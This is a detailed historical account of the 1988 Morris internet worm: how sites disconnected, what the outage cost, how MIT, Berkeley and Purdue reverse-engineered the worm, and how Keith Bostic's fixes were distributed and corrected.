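MIT and Berkeley kept their outside links throughout. Eichin and Rochlis write that MIT's network group "loathed the thought" of severing them. The campus connection stayed open during the Media Lab, mathematics and computer science shutdowns.

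### The mailbridges

The Defense Communications Agency made the largest single cut. On Thursday it looped back the ports on both sides of the mailbridges, so traffic from either network was sent back to that network. Russ Mundy of the agency told the post-mortem meeting that the bridges were closed from 11:30 am that day until 11 am on Friday.

The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail bridges between ARPANET and MILNET too late to keep the worm off MILNET, because it had entered a MILNET host at the Ballistic Research Laboratory on Wednesday night. The agency took six and a half hours to act after Clifford Stoll alerted the operations centres, and it did not explain the delay in its account. Acting as soon as Stoll called would have limited further crossings but would not have kept MILNET from being infected.

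Closing the bridges could still stop machines on one network from reinfecting machines on the other, which had some value while sites were cleaning up. But the worm could keep spreading within MILNET, and nobody measured how many later infections would have crossed the bridges had they stayed open.

The closure also blocked mail between the two networks while Keith Bostic of Berkeley was still posting repairs. He posted a correction to his first sendmail repair at 11:12 am, 18 minutes before the bridges closed, and a repair for fingerd at 10:18 that night, almost 11 hours after they closed. A MILNET site that relied on mail from ARPANET could not have received the fingerd repair until the bridges reopened.

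The sources disagree about when the gateways came back. Muuss, who led the Ballistic Research Laboratory's team, puts it at 6:45 am on Friday. According to the agency's longer account, it opened MILNET early on Friday at the laboratory's request and turned the remaining machines back on later that day, so Muuss probably recorded the first reopening and Mundy the last. Based on those times, MILNET sites waited between eight and a half and nearly 13 hours for the fingerd repair, unless they got it by telephone or some other way.

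Muuss also wrote in his notes for Thursday that the agency ordered MILNET hosts to shut down, which would have been a much more drastic step. In its own account, the agency mentions only the bridges.

### Time offline and hours of work

The table lists the times and costs that the National Computer Security Center, Eichin and Rochlis, Muuss, Scherlis and GAO recorded. All times are Eastern.

| Site | What it cut | Off | Back | Time off | Reported cost |
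|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI Computer Science Laboratory | Its gateway | Thursday morning | Thursday morning | About 2 hours | About 3 hours of work |
| MIT mathematics department | Gateway to the campus | Thursday 10:15 am | Thursday 3:15 pm | 5 hours | Not recorded |
| DARPA computer science office | Network links, then power | Overnight, Wednesday to Thursday | By about 6 pm Thursday | Under 18 hours | Not recorded |
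| MIT Media Lab | The building's link to the campus | Thursday 11:30 am | Friday 2:30 pm | 27 hours | Not recorded |
| Livermore | Outside links and internal networks | Thursday 4:48 am | Friday noon | 31 hours | $100,000 |
| Ballistic Research Laboratory | Link to MILNET | Thursday 10 am | Tuesday noon (planned) | 122 hours | About 1,500 hours of work |
| NASA Ames | Outside links | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | $72,500 |
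| Boston University | Outside links | By Thursday noon | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Berkeley and the MIT campus | No outside links | | | None | Not recorded |

The Ballistic Research Laboratory reported about 500 hours of work by its response team and another 1,000 by other staff, compared with three hours at SRI. The worm infected only one or two of the Army laboratory's hosts. By noon on Thursday, two hours after leaving MILNET, the staff had finished checking their internal network and found no worm on it. The hours should therefore not be attributed to a long disconnection.

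The laboratory then stayed off the network for five more days by choice. The team studied the worm's code and wrote a program to search the laboratory's machines for the same security holes. The program was running by noon on Monday, and the team installed repaired software that afternoon. The laboratory had about 200 networked systems, so the team's 500 hours of work averaged two and a half hours per system. The team spent much of that time on analysis and on testing machines that the worm had never reached. Muuss described the disruption to the laboratory's other work as minor.

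The laboratory also had some contact with the outside. At 11 pm on Thursday the team connected one specially protected computer to MILNET, hoping to catch a copy of the worm for study. It caught one at half past midnight on Saturday. Throughout the emergency the staff kept six four-line telephones busy.

SRI took three hours to shut the gateway, correct the mail programs, clean the machines and return to service. The staff considered themselves lucky because the worm had reached only a small network of Sun computers, whose tables listed few other hosts for it to attack. Some of SRI's other gateways stayed down until Friday morning, so the two hours in the table apply to only one laboratory at the institute.

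GAO attributes the losses at Livermore and NASA Ames mainly to staff time. Neither figure separates time spent removing the worm from time lost because the network was off.

### Why stopping mail worked badly

Eichin and Rochlis rated the defences that sites had tried. They judged full isolation simple and very effective, though often inconvenient. Turning off mail was just as simple, but they judged it ineffective, and it inconvenienced other sites too.

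Turning off mail failed to stop the worm because sendmail was only one of its routes. An infected machine with its mail off, which Eichin and Rochlis call "a safe haven for the virus", kept attacking others, and its administrator could no longer receive instructions for cleaning it.

Shutting down mail harmed other sites because many messages passed through relays, computers that stored mail and sent it on. When a relay shut down, every site that depended on it lost mail service, even if that site had chosen to stay connected. The CSNET relay was off for most of the crisis, so Andy Sudduth's warning waited there for nearly two days. Spafford says that disconnected systems also slowed the spread of Berkeley's first repairs.

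Usenet, a collection of discussion groups copied from computer to computer, gave people another way to get news of the worm. Berkeley posted its fixes there and to mailing lists, but some sites had turned off Usenet too.

The shutdowns were one of several causes of delay. The worm's traffic had saturated parts of the network, and the TCP-IP list was slow for separate reasons. Phil Lapsley and Mike Karels of Berkeley told the MIT group that mail to the list moved quickly only if someone telephoned Mark Lottor at SRI and asked him to push the queue through by hand. Any of these problems, or several together, might have delayed a particular message.

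Los Alamos received the first repair at about 6 pm on Thursday, 12 hours after Berkeley posted it and eight hours after the Energy Department advised its hosts to leave ARPANET. Disconnection may have caused some of that delay, but the proceedings do not record whether Los Alamos followed the advice, and its staff blamed the poor information they were getting.

### The case for leaving and the case for staying

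Disconnecting worked even if nobody understood the worm. Livermore found out at 6:30 am that the sendmail fix did not keep a machine clean, and Berkeley's fix for fingerd came almost 16 hours later. In between, an isolated machine was safe from new outside attacks by any route. Unplugging a cable was also easier than judging a fix for an administrator with no expert to call on. Los Alamos, for example, had no Unix specialist on site and struggled to work out which fixes were reliable.

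Livermore, the Ballistic Research Laboratory and the Media Lab all had the worm inside before they asked for or made their main cuts, so isolation gave them time to clean up without fresh attacks from outside but did not stop copies already spreading between their own machines. To stop that internal spread, the Statistics Center would have needed to separate its hosts from one another, as Reinhold and Zanarotti did when they unplugged the Unix machines.

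Isolation also helped other sites, because an infected site that left the network stopped attacking them. The Army laboratory took seven hours to fully isolate its infected host after seeing it attack other machines. Disconnecting it sooner might have spared some of its targets.

People needed the network to learn how to protect themselves. In his first message, at 5:58 am on Thursday, Bostic advised administrators to rename the compiler and the linker, the two programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The worm had to compile its bootstrap on every new victim, so the change blocked all its routes, including those nobody had discovered yet. Sites that followed the advice could stay connected in reasonable safety, but a site that had already stopped its mail might never see the message and learn that it could reconnect.

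A site that disconnected got most of the protection for itself, but the loss of communication also affected everyone who wanted news from it or relied on it to relay traffic. One site's departure made little difference, but if every site had disconnected, the programmers analysing the worm would have had no network over which to publish their repairs. This possibility worried participants at the post-mortem meeting enough that they proposed an emergency telephone network.

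Eichin and Rochlis argue that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble hurt both themselves and the community. They say MIT and Berkeley were able to collaborate because neither had gone offline. Early on Friday the two groups exchanged the source code they had reconstructed, which would have been hard to do by telephone. Disconnection also caused a smaller delay inside MIT. Shepard had recorded hundreds of megabytes of network traffic that could settle a question about the worm's behaviour, but the recordings were on a machine at the Laboratory for Computer Science, which was still off the network at midnight on Thursday. He had to go back there to check them, and his answer took an hour or two.

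Jeff Schiller, who managed MIT's network, compared the internet to a road system. Anyone can drive to a house and probably break in, he said, but that is no reason to close the roads. Muuss and Stoll also argued afterwards that defences belonged on individual hosts, not in the network. Yet Muuss's laboratory had the longest recorded disconnection, and Stoll had suggested on Thursday morning that MILNET sites might want to disconnect. This fits their argument if disconnection was a stopgap until the hosts could be secured.

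According to Scherlis, many sites compromised by disconnecting most of their computers but leaving one or two running to keep in touch with other sites and watch the worm. He also says that most systems programmers managed to stay online by killing copies of the worm as they appeared. The compromise let sites keep sharing information while exposing few machines, and it looks like the best available choice. But it required someone skilled enough to look after the exposed machines, and at Utah even killing copies continuously could not keep up with the worm.

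Nobody ran a controlled comparison of sites that disconnected and sites that stayed connected, and the surviving figures are not a substitute for one. MIT and Berkeley did well while connected, but unlike many other sites, they had the Unix source code and people who knew it thoroughly. MIT's Project Athena had also already turned off sendmail's debugging option on its main servers, and the worm could not infect MIT's gateways because they ran the institute's own software instead of Unix. Staying connected was therefore less dangerous for MIT than it would have been for a laboratory with a part-time administrator and many unpatched Suns.

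The 1988 accounts are not enough to determine how many infections the disconnections prevented, or how many lasted longer because a repair arrived late. A fair comparison would need sites with similar staff and similar numbers of vulnerable machines, some of which disconnected at the same stage of the infection while others stayed connected. It would also need a record of when each site received the repairs and how often the worm returned. The accounts include some of this information for about a dozen sites, but those sites counted their hours differently.

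## How Berkeley, MIT and Purdue took the worm apart

On Thursday 3 November, administrators had to decide whether to cut their links or trust a repair without knowing what the worm could do. According to Eichin and Rochlis, the programmers who studied it wanted to know how to stop further attacks, whether the worm had destroyed or altered data, and whether it had left "time bombs" to go off later. Watching infected machines could show how it attacked. But someone had to get a copy and read its instructions to rule out a time bomb, because a machine that seemed healthy could still hold code that would erase its files later.

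### Capturing a copy

The bootstrap, the 99-line program that fetched the rest of the worm, was easy to obtain because the worm mailed it as readable source code. According to Scherlis, hosts without the sendmail flaw returned the message to the postmaster's mailbox at the infected site. Anyone who looked there found the whole text.

The main program travelled as machine code and deleted its files once it was in memory. It also turned off core dumps, though Seeley points out that there are other ways to get one. At 1:30 pm on Thursday, Dan Geer and Jeff Schiller went to MIT's Statistics Center and took both the VAX and the Sun versions from infected machines. Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o, members of a student computing group at MIT, obtained the VAX version from a machine at the Laboratory for Computer Science. They also got a core dump of the running worm, which preserved the data it held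 in memory.

Spafford wrote in his 1988 report that Berkeley and MIT had copies by late Wednesday night, and in his 1991 paper that they had them by early Thursday morning. MIT's chronology mentions no copy before Thursday afternoon, so Spafford's times probably apply only to Berkeley. Peter Yee sent a warning from Berkeley at 2:28 am that described the two versions and noted the program's built-in tables for encrypting passwords, so somebody there must have looked inside a copy by then.

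### Finding the fingerd route

Investigators discovered the worm's use of fingerd before anyone had decompiled the program. At about 6 pm on Thursday, Ron Hoffmann of MIT's network group saw the worm trying to log in to a router from a machine that people had believed immune because its sendmail had the debugging option turned off. The worm was running on that machine under the user name "nobody". Fingerd was the only network service there that used that name, so the worm had to be getting in through it.

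The MIT group called Berkeley, where programmers confirmed its suspicion. They could add only that the worm was "shoving some garbage" at fingerd, although Edward Wang's explanation of the attack had been in Mike Karels's mailbox for ten hours.

At first the MIT group could not see how fingerd could be at fault. It was very short and started only one other program, whose location was fixed in the code, so an outsider could not substitute a different one. The worm might have tampered with fingerd itself, so the group checked the dates on the files and compared them with good copies on a read-only disk. Nothing had changed, so the flaw had to be in fingerd as Berkeley had distributed it.

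Bill Sommerfeld, of Apollo Computer and Project Athena, guessed that the cause was a buffer overflow, and when he read the source code he found that fingerd had no protection against one. To check that an attacker could exploit this, he wrote a harmless program that used the flaw to make fingerd send back the word "Bozo!". MIT telephoned Berkeley with an example of the flaw at about six, according to Seeley, or at seven, according to Spafford.

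Programmers at three other universities worked out the same attack that day.

| Eastern time | Who explained the attack | What happened to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 8:07 am | Edward Wang, Berkeley | Sat unread in a colleague's mailbox |
| About 6:00 pm | Mike Rowan and Mike Spitzer, Purdue | Failed to leave the campus, according to Spafford |
| 6:00 to 7:00 pm | Bill Sommerfeld, MIT | Reached Berkeley by telephone; he mailed out a description at 12:50 am on Friday |
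| 7:21 pm | Liudvikas Bukys, University of Rochester | Appeared in a Usenet group |
| 7:37 pm | Tim Becker, University of Rochester | Reached the administrators on Spafford's mailing list |

Eichin and Rochlis give a different account of Purdue's message. They report that Rowan and Spitzer forwarded their discovery to Spafford and to Keith Bostic at Berkeley, but that it "went unrecognized" in the rush. Both accounts could be true, since Spafford was on the same campus and a failure in mail leaving Purdue would have stopped only Bostic's copy.

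Purdue and MIT solved the problem at almost the same time and from the same clue, which was that machines with a repaired sendmail kept getting infected. Rochester's messages seem to have been the first written explanations to reach other sites, nearly 12 hours after Wang wrote his. Wang had done the difficult part alone at Berkeley by breakfast time, and most of the later effort went into repeating his work.

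### Reading the disguised text

Programmers normally begin analyzing a program by listing its readable text, which reveals details such as the files it opens and the commands it runs. This produced nothing useful with the worm because Morris had disguised the text.

A computer stores each letter as eight binary digits. The worm stored its text with the first and last digits of every letter flipped. Flipping the same two digits again restores the original. The letter "s", for example, is 01110011. With its first and last digits flipped, it becomes 11110010, which is not an ordinary letter. The built-in list of passwords had only the first digit flipped. Spafford notes that someone who tried this simpler correction on the rest of the text would still get nonsense, with "sh" coming out as "ri".

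Zanarotti and Ts'o soon recognised the pattern and began decoding the text by hand. By nine on Thursday evening Ts'o had written a program to do it, and MIT had all the worm's text except the password list. The disguise was weak, because it changed every letter in the same way and there were only 255 possible changes to try, but it took Morris some trouble to apply. Spafford could not tell how Morris had put the altered text into the program, and thought Morris must have used a special tool or a modified compiler. Spafford took this effort as strong evidence that Morris wanted to hinder anyone analysing the worm.

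At about the same time, Zanarotti and Ts'o found the network address of a Berkeley computer called ernie inside the program. Zanarotti told Jon Rochlis of MIT's network group, and the people working there called Berkeley, but nobody seemed to know why the address was in the worm. If infected machines were sending messages to ernie, someone might be collecting stolen information or waiting to send orders. Late on Thursday the MIT group thought they saw messages going to ernie and replies coming back. Tim Shepard's recordings of Thursday morning's traffic showed nothing unusual going there, so the group had been mistaken about the replies. The code later showed that a bug had stopped the messages, because the worm opened one type of connection and then tried to use another.

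### From machine code to C

According to Scherlis, the main program contained about 60,000 bytes of code and data. Turning that into something a person could follow took two steps, one much harder than the other.

A disassembler does the first step automatically, translating each machine-code instruction into a short written form such as "copy this value" or "jump to that line if the result is zero". The output is accurate but almost unreadable, because it lists thousands of tiny operations with no indication of their purpose. Decompiling means working out what groups of these instructions do together and rewriting them in a language such as C. In 1988 people did most of this by hand. They had to recognise, for instance, that one stretch of instructions was a loop and that it went through a list of hosts.

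Morris had stripped out most of the names he had given to parts of his program, but a few survived. A password-guessing routine was still called "cracksome", and the variable that made a surplus copy stop was still called "pleasequit". In a draft that the National Computer Security Center printed, Eichin remarked that Morris could easily have given "cracksome" a random name. He thought this somewhat supported the idea that the worm had got out before it was finished.

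The analysts could check their C translation by compiling it and comparing the result with the captured program. If the two matched, the translation was right, regardless of what they thought the code was for.

Berkeley began taking the worm apart on Thursday evening, after Dave Pare arrived at 7:26 pm Eastern time with special tools for the job. The National Computer Security Center puts the start at 8 pm, and Spafford puts it at 9:30. Seeley, who was there, recalls crowded offices, people coming and going, and an order of calzones.

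At MIT, Zanarotti and Ts'o had already rewritten much of the main module when they joined the larger group around midnight. That group had just seen the worm lead the eleven o'clock television news and had decided to work on it in earnest. Mark Eichin took charge of dividing up the routines. He was in practice because he had recently taken apart the code in some memory chips, and he had slept until late afternoon. The draft lists seven people on the team, with Eichin and Zanarotti as its leaders.

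The MIT chronology shows how quickly the pieces fell into place:

| Friday morning | Progress at MIT |
|---|---|
| 1:55 | Eichin finds the first bug in the worm, in the routine that lists a machine's network connections |
| 2:04 | Zanarotti has a version of the main module that compiles |
| 2:45 | Eichin starts on the routine that checks for other copies |
| 3:06 | Ts'o works out how one routine builds a table of possible targets |
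| 3:17 | Ts'o and Hal Birkeland identify the password-encryption routine |
| 3:28 | Eichin finishes the check for other copies; Ts'o finishes the routine that shuffles lists |

Eichin took on the worm's check for other copies of itself because it was puzzling the programmers at Berkeley, and he finished it in 43 minutes. This is the only clear case of one site taking over a problem from the other. Otherwise, each group worked through the whole program on its own.

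The Berkeley and MIT groups had meant to cooperate more closely. At 2:20 am MIT called Bostic and arranged to exchange code through an MIT computer, but he could not persuade his programmers to stop and gather their work. MIT called again at 5:45. By then several people at Berkeley had gone to sleep, and the person who answered Bostic's telephone suspected that the callers might be the worm's author. The callers offered a number that he could check in the network's public directory. He never called back, but the groups exchanged their code anyway.

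Spafford later complained that the response as a whole had involved much duplicated effort. The duplication did some good in analyzing the code, since two groups that read the same code separately are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. At 3:17 a.m., for example, Ts'o and Birkeland wrongly concluded that the worm's encryption routine was the same as the standard one in the Unix library, which left everyone wondering why Morris had included it. It was a faster version, which let the worm try more passwords.

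### Watching the worm on a test network

Another way to study the worm was to let it run and record what it did. Eichin and Rochlis compare this to observing a disease's symptoms instead of analysing the virus's DNA.

By 1 am on Friday, the MIT group had set up what they called the "virus net". One workstation was the intended victim. A second workstation and an IBM PC recorded all the traffic. The group planned to put the names of other machines in many places on the victim to see where the worm looked for targets and in what order it attacked them.

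A device called a bridge separated these machines from the rest of the campus network and kept out irrelevant traffic, but it did not isolate them completely, because MIT's workstations needed central servers to store their files and look up addresses. The group could have built a system that ran alone, but they did not want to take the time and did not think the danger to other machines was great enough to require it, even though nobody fully understood the worm yet. When the worm attacked one more machine in a way they had not seen before, Jon Rochlis said it felt like the film *Aliens*, and the group found the sight scary and beyond their control.

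But first they had to infect the victim machine, which was surprisingly hard. The worm had to be given certain instructions when it started, including the names of its own files. Seeley found that if the bootstrap's source code was not among those files, the worm stopped without an error message, perhaps a measure to frustrate people experimenting with it. The MIT group could not start the worm until they had decompiled enough of it to learn which instructions it needed. John Kohl got it running at 3:40 am.

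The worm then tried to connect to every gateway in the victim's routing table through the remote-login, mail and finger services. Later it tried to get into one of them with rsh and rexec. This behavior matched what the programmers were finding in the code.

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory chose to wait for the worm to attack. On Thursday night, Mike Muuss's team put a protected computer on MILNET, with an operating system modified to log everything the worm did. Even with Berkeley's help, they had to wait 25 and a half hours for an infection, until half past midnight on Saturday.

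The accounts do not explain the delay, but it has several likely causes. The Defense Communications Agency had closed the mailbridges, so for at least the first seven or eight hours only copies already on MILNET could reach the machine. The worm also found most of its targets in other hosts' files and routing tables, and few of these would have listed a computer that had just joined the network. By Friday evening, not many copies were left to infect it. Clifford Stoll thought that sites had "pretty much eliminated" the worm by six o'clock.

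Muuss's notes suggest that Berkeley's reconstructed source code reached the laboratory at about the same time as the live worm. Six hours later, the whole laboratory lost power. The team decompiled two more of the worm's attack routines by Monday morning, but described its contribution as fairly modest. MIT's experiment had already shown what the worm did when it ran. MIT had the worm running about 21 hours before the laboratory caught its copy, because the people reading the code could work out how to start it.

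### When did they finish?

The published completion times range over a week.

| Eastern time | Reported state of the work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 November, 5:00 am | MIT finishes | National Computer Security Center |
| Friday, 9:00 am | Berkeley finishes | National Computer Security Center |
| Friday, 3:36 pm | Ts'o announces that both groups have completely disassembled the worm | Seeley |
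| Saturday 5 November | A preliminary source version is complete | Scherlis |
| Monday 7 November | Berkeley is still decompiling at three terminals | National Computer Security Center |
| Friday 11 November, 3:38 am | Berkeley installs the full source code with comments | Seeley |

Most of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as finished. Seeley also has an entry for nine o'clock on Friday morning, but he describes the worm then as "almost completely disassembled and largely decompiled". The Berkeley team left at that point for a couple of hours' sleep before going back to their workshop. The National Computer Security Center, which got its time from Phil Lapsley of Berkeley, seems to have counted the job as finished when the team stopped for the night.

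MIT's time may have a similar explanation. The centre credits it to Rochlis, whose draft chronology has the worm running on the test network by 5 am and describes the decompiling as "almost done". The finished MIT paper gives no exact time. It says the group worked on other routines "throughout the morning" and that a decompiled version existed by Friday morning.

Scherlis's Saturday date fits a version complete enough to show to someone else. The final entry refers to code with every part explained, which was harder to produce. Seeley (1988), in *'A Tour of the Worm' is available for ftp*, says that he spent many long nights after 3 November finishing the decompilation and adding comments, which resulted in more than 3,200 lines of C. Both groups therefore understood the worm's main behaviour by Friday morning, but nobody had a full, documented reconstruction until the following week.

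### What Purdue and Utah contributed

Purdue's programmers used a disassembler called unas. On 9 November, one of them, Rich Kulawiec, offered it to other sites along with its disassembly of the worm, and the National Computer Security Center protested. Eichin and Rochlis thought the centre's concern was misplaced, because any infected site could easily produce a disassembly. They considered the decompiled code a far greater risk, since anyone who had it could change a line or two and release a more harmful worm.

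Several groups had each found their own tools of this kind. Pare had his, Purdue had unas, and Ts'o had written his decoding program from scratch. Participants in the post-mortem meeting called reverse engineering "complicated, tedious and computer specific" and recommended a common set of tools for future emergencies.

Purdue's other major contribution was Spafford's report, which he finished on 29 November and revised on 8 December. He compared three reconstructions of the worm: two in C, which he describes as completely independent, and one in the VAX's assembly language, the form a disassembler produces. They differed only in the most minor details. One of the C versions compiled into a program identical to the captured worm apart from insignificant differences. This match is the best evidence that the analysts had read the worm correctly, since it does not depend on anyone's judgement.

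Spafford examined the worm routine by routine and found faults that would have been hard to see from outside. For example, Morris had left a value out of one instruction in the code that exploited a guessed password. The code still worked on VAX and Sun computers because he had mistakenly supplied an extra value to the previous instruction, and on those machines it happened to be in the right place. The worm also tried to delete a file it never created, which Spafford took to be a remnant of an earlier version.

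Seeley, of the University of Utah, joined the decompiling team at Berkeley on Thursday. By 17 November he had finished a draft of *A Tour of the Worm*, written for ordinary Unix users who wanted to know what the worm had done without reading code. He gave as much weight to what the worm did not do. It did not delete or change other people's files, interfere with logs, hide traps for users to set off later, or send the passwords it had guessed to anyone. Seeley warned that those accounts were still not safe, because a person could guess the same passwords.

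On 10 December, Kulawiec (1988) announced in *Three papers on Internet worm available via FTP* that people could download the Spafford, Seeley and MIT papers from a computer at Purdue. He asked them to do so late at night or early in the morning to avoid slowing the machine down.

### The Unix workshop

Experts who had come for Berkeley's Unix workshop helped decompile the worm. The university's representative told the post-mortem meeting that they had "luckily happened to be in town". The experts knew the operating system in detail and were near the group that maintained it.

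The timing also had a drawback, because the administrators at the workshop were away from their own machines when the worm struck. Seeley writes of disaster erupting "at home" while they were in California. Others had planned to fly in on Thursday but had to stay and deal with the worm.

MIT's progress suggests that the analysis did not depend on the workshop. A team of about seven people, most of them from MIT, got at least as far as Berkeley by Friday morning. Don Alvarez of MIT later observed that small, isolated groups, apparently of three to five people, had done most of the work during the emergency. A few people who knew Unix well and could sit together were enough. Without the workshop, Berkeley would probably have taken longer, and there might have been only one good reconstruction by the weekend instead of two to compare.

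### What decompiling achieved

The decompiling did little to produce the main repairs. Bostic posted his first repair for sendmail more than 13 hours before Pare arrived, and his repair for fingerd less than three hours after Berkeley began decompiling. Scherlis says that people discovered the methods of attack by monitoring the worm's activity, and that the analysis project began once the clean-up was under way. Hoffmann's discovery, for example, required a user name and some knowledge of which services used it.

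The main value of decompiling was arguably reassurance that the worm contained no hidden destructive code. By Friday morning, according to Eichin and Rochlis, the analysis had gone far enough to show that the worm was harmless, but had not yet explained why it spread so fast. Before a noon press conference, the team briefed James Bruce, an MIT vice-president, on what they considered important, starting with the point that the worm had not destroyed any data or tried to.

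Only reading the code could have justified that statement. Shepard had checked one computer on Thursday and found no altered files, but he could not tell from this what the worm might do later. The decoded text showed which files the worm referred to, but not what it did with them. The test network showed its behaviour over a few hours. The worm did have a timed action: after 12 hours, it cleared part of its list of hosts and started again. This was harmless, but a team that had started the worm at 3:40 am would not have seen it until the middle of Friday afternoon. If the action had been to erase the disk, someone reading the code could have found it in advance.

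Besides reassuring administrators about their data, the reconstructed code showed them whether the worm had any more ways in. They had repaired sendmail and then learned about fingerd, so they could not assume there were no others. Muuss listed several supposed methods of attack that proved to be "flukes", including one through a database program and another through the system's accounting software. Administrators could discover new routes by observing the worm, but they needed the code to confirm that the list was complete and stop looking for routes that did not exist.

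The analysis also helped sites find weak passwords. Programmers extracted the worm's list of 432 likely passwords and sent it to many sites, and someone posted a program that repeated the worm's guesses so that administrators could test their own machines. This required decoding the list and understanding the guessing routine, but not reconstructing the whole worm.

Spafford concluded that the worm was benign in intent "if there was only one version". An attacker could have released a harmless worm across the internet and a destructive one on a few chosen machines, where people would have assumed it was the same program. The bootstrap had room to fetch 20 files but fetched only three, which led people to speculate that Morris had planned a larger version. Spafford thought a second version highly unlikely, given the code and the circumstances. Ruling it out would have required comparing copies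 of the worm from many sites, and nobody had organised that.

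## How fixes were distributed, checked and argued over

Administrators had been installing fixes for about a day before anyone finished reading the worm's code. Most of the fixes came from Keith Bostic, of the Berkeley group that maintained BSD Unix, who sent four postings between Thursday morning and Friday afternoon. Each posting after the first corrected or replaced something in an earlier one.

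| Eastern time | What Bostic told administrators to do | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 5:54 am | Disable debugging in sendmail; rename the compiler and linker; kill suspicious processes | An empty command could turn debugging back on at sites without source code |
| Thursday, 11:12 am | Use a different value in the sendmail patch | Fingerd was still open |
| Thursday, 10:18 pm | Replace fingerd; apply a new sendmail patch | Some copies arrived garbled |
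| Friday, 5:04 pm | Install a fresh copy of fingerd; rename the linker for a few days | Users still had weak passwords |

### Four postings from Berkeley

According to a timestamp in the first patch, somebody at Berkeley edited sendmail's source code at 4:21 am Eastern time. At 5:54, Bostic (1988) posted *V1.67 (Virus posting)* to a newsgroup for Berkeley's own fixes, listing three changes that he believed would "immunize your system". Four minutes later he mailed the same text, marked "READ THIS IMMEDIATELY", to Spafford and to Rick Adams of the Center for Seismic Studies, and asked them to post it wherever they thought appropriate. Adams (1988) did so later that day. According to Seeley, Bostic also mailed his fixes directly to important administrators around the country.

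A site with sendmail's source code could disable debugging by removing one line and recompiling. Many sites had only the compiled program and had to edit that directly. Sendmail kept a table of the commands it would accept, and Bostic explained how to find the word "debug" in the file and overwrite its first two letters with zeros. Some versions of the search tool gave positions in octal (base 8) instead of decimal, and an administrator who confused the two would have changed the wrong part of the program. Participants in the National Computer Security Center's meeting noted that many operators had difficulty applying the fixes.

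The zeros also opened a new hole. Programs written in C treat a zero as the end of a piece of text, so sendmail now had a command with a blank name. The worm's request for "debug" failed, but anyone could switch debugging on by sending an empty command line, as Eichin and Rochlis explain. In his second posting, Bostic told administrators to use a value that does not stand for any letter. Sites that had followed his first instructions promptly had been running the faulty patch for up to five hours.

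Bostic's first patch for sites without source code left the debugging command in sendmail, under a name nobody was likely to type. On Thursday night, Bostic (1988), in *V1.69 (Virus posting #3)*, conceded that it had "only prevented the current attacker". His new patch overwrote "debug" with "showq", the name of the command just before it in the table. Sendmail searched the table from the top, so it would stop at the real "showq" and never reach the debugging entry. Administrators had to apply the new patch to the original program, which was difficult for anyone who had not followed his advice to save a copy.

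The same posting contained a complete new version of fingerd. Unlike the old one, it stopped reading once it had filled the 512 bytes set aside for the query. Eichin and Rochlis say that Bostic also made the program exit instead of returning, so it would never use an overwritten return address. The copy in the newsgroup's archive still returns, but the length limit was enough to stop the attack.

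On Friday afternoon, Bostic (1988) sent fingerd again because some sites had received a damaged copy. Those sites may have waited almost 19 hours for a usable one. Bostic hoped this message, *V1.70 (Virus (really worm) posting #4)*, would be the last posting. Spafford's chronology lists a reposting at 2:20 pm and a separate, final set of patches at 5:20, but the times are exactly three hours apart, which suggests that he counted one message twice, once in Pacific time.

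Bostic also offered three repairs to the worm itself, for "individuals wishing to continue to run the worm". One corrected the bug that Mark Eichin had found at MIT at 1:55 that morning. Bostic had phoned the MIT group at about three o'clock to ask whether they liked the idea, and they agreed "with glee".

### Defences that worked against every route

Until Thursday night, Bostic's advice to rename the compiler and linker protected sites better than his sendmail patch, because it stopped the worm whichever way it got in. On a new host, the worm used both programs twice, first to turn the bootstrap into a runnable program and then to join the main program to the host's library of standard routines. Bostic gave this advice two hours before Edward Wang worked out the fingerd attack.

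Renaming prevented people on the host from compiling their own programs in the usual way. It also did not stop copies of the worm that were already running, which could go on guessing passwords and attacking other machines.

Purdue's administrators found a defence that did not require changing the compiler. They met at four on Thursday afternoon, and from the captured files they thought they could block the worm by creating a directory named "sh" in the area for temporary files where it assembled itself. After repeated attempts, they verified by 9:20 pm that this worked.

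The method worked because Morris had planned for a file that the worm could not delete, but not for a directory. The worm tried to name its program "sh", so its instructions deleted any existing file of that name and then checked whether an ordinary file called "sh" was still there. If so, the worm used a random name. The delete command left a directory in place, and the check ignored it because it was not an ordinary file, so the worm tried to write its program under a name that was already taken, and failed. Page (1988) records in *A Report On The InterNet Worm* that administrators called this fix "the condom". It depended on one name in the worm's instructions, so a slightly altered worm would have got past it.

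The worm attacked Rice University's main mail gateway but could not infect it because the disk was too full to hold the worm's files. LeFebvre (1988) reported this in *Sun-Spots Digest, v7n4*, an issue of a newsletter for users of Sun computers.

Another homemade remedy probably achieved little. Page describes people adding a small module to the library that the worm linked with. The module set the variable "pleasequit" in advance so that a new copy of the worm would stop after one round. But copies did not quit at once even with the variable set, and in his draft for the post-mortem meeting Eichin expected the trick to do "very little" to slow the worm.

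At 2:50 pm on Thursday, Spafford warned that the sendmail patch was not enough by itself. He later complained that people at Berkeley and MIT had known this for over 12 hours and never publicised it. The complaint is only partly fair to Bostic, who had written in his first posting that the worm also seemed to use rsh and broken passwords. But he did not warn readers that the sendmail patch would fail if they skipped the other two changes.

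Purdue's warning, which LeFebvre reprinted, also explained how to clean a group of machines that trusted one another, as sites like MIT's Statistics Center needed to do. Administrators should repair sendmail on every machine and then shut them all down at the same time, because a copy still in one machine's memory could reinfect the rest. Before restarting, they should delete any waiting mail that contained the worm's commands.

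### How the fixes travelled

Usenet carried the repairs widely but slowly, since each computer passed messages on to the next. Bostic's third posting went through at least eight other machines and took almost 14 hours to reach Northwestern University.

Some administrators received outdated advice because editors and volunteers copied messages from one forum to another. LeFebvre assembled his special issue late Thursday night, largely from messages that had appeared elsewhere. It included Bostic's first two postings but not the fingerd repair, which was two and a half hours old by then. The issue appeared in the Sun newsgroup at about 12:40 pm on Friday, so its readers got a sendmail patch that Bostic had replaced the night before.

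In the same issue, Francis Kam of the University of Houston reported finding the worm on several machines and listed eight steps he took without knowing which ones mattered. He patched sendmail and restarted the machines. He also removed the lists of trusted hosts, closed public file transfer, stopped users from logging in to the servers and checked the permissions on system files. Removing the trust lists closed one of the worm's routes, but closing public file transfer had no effect on the worm because it never used that service.

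The phage list, named after a kind of virus that destroys bacteria, was faster. It began with the warning that Spafford forwarded to more than 30 administrators on Thursday morning. They exchanged messages about the worm all day, and at 9:20 pm Spafford turned the group into a mailing list, which grew to over 300 recipients. Eichin and Rochlis called it "invaluable" because it seemed to have the right people on it and to work almost in real time.

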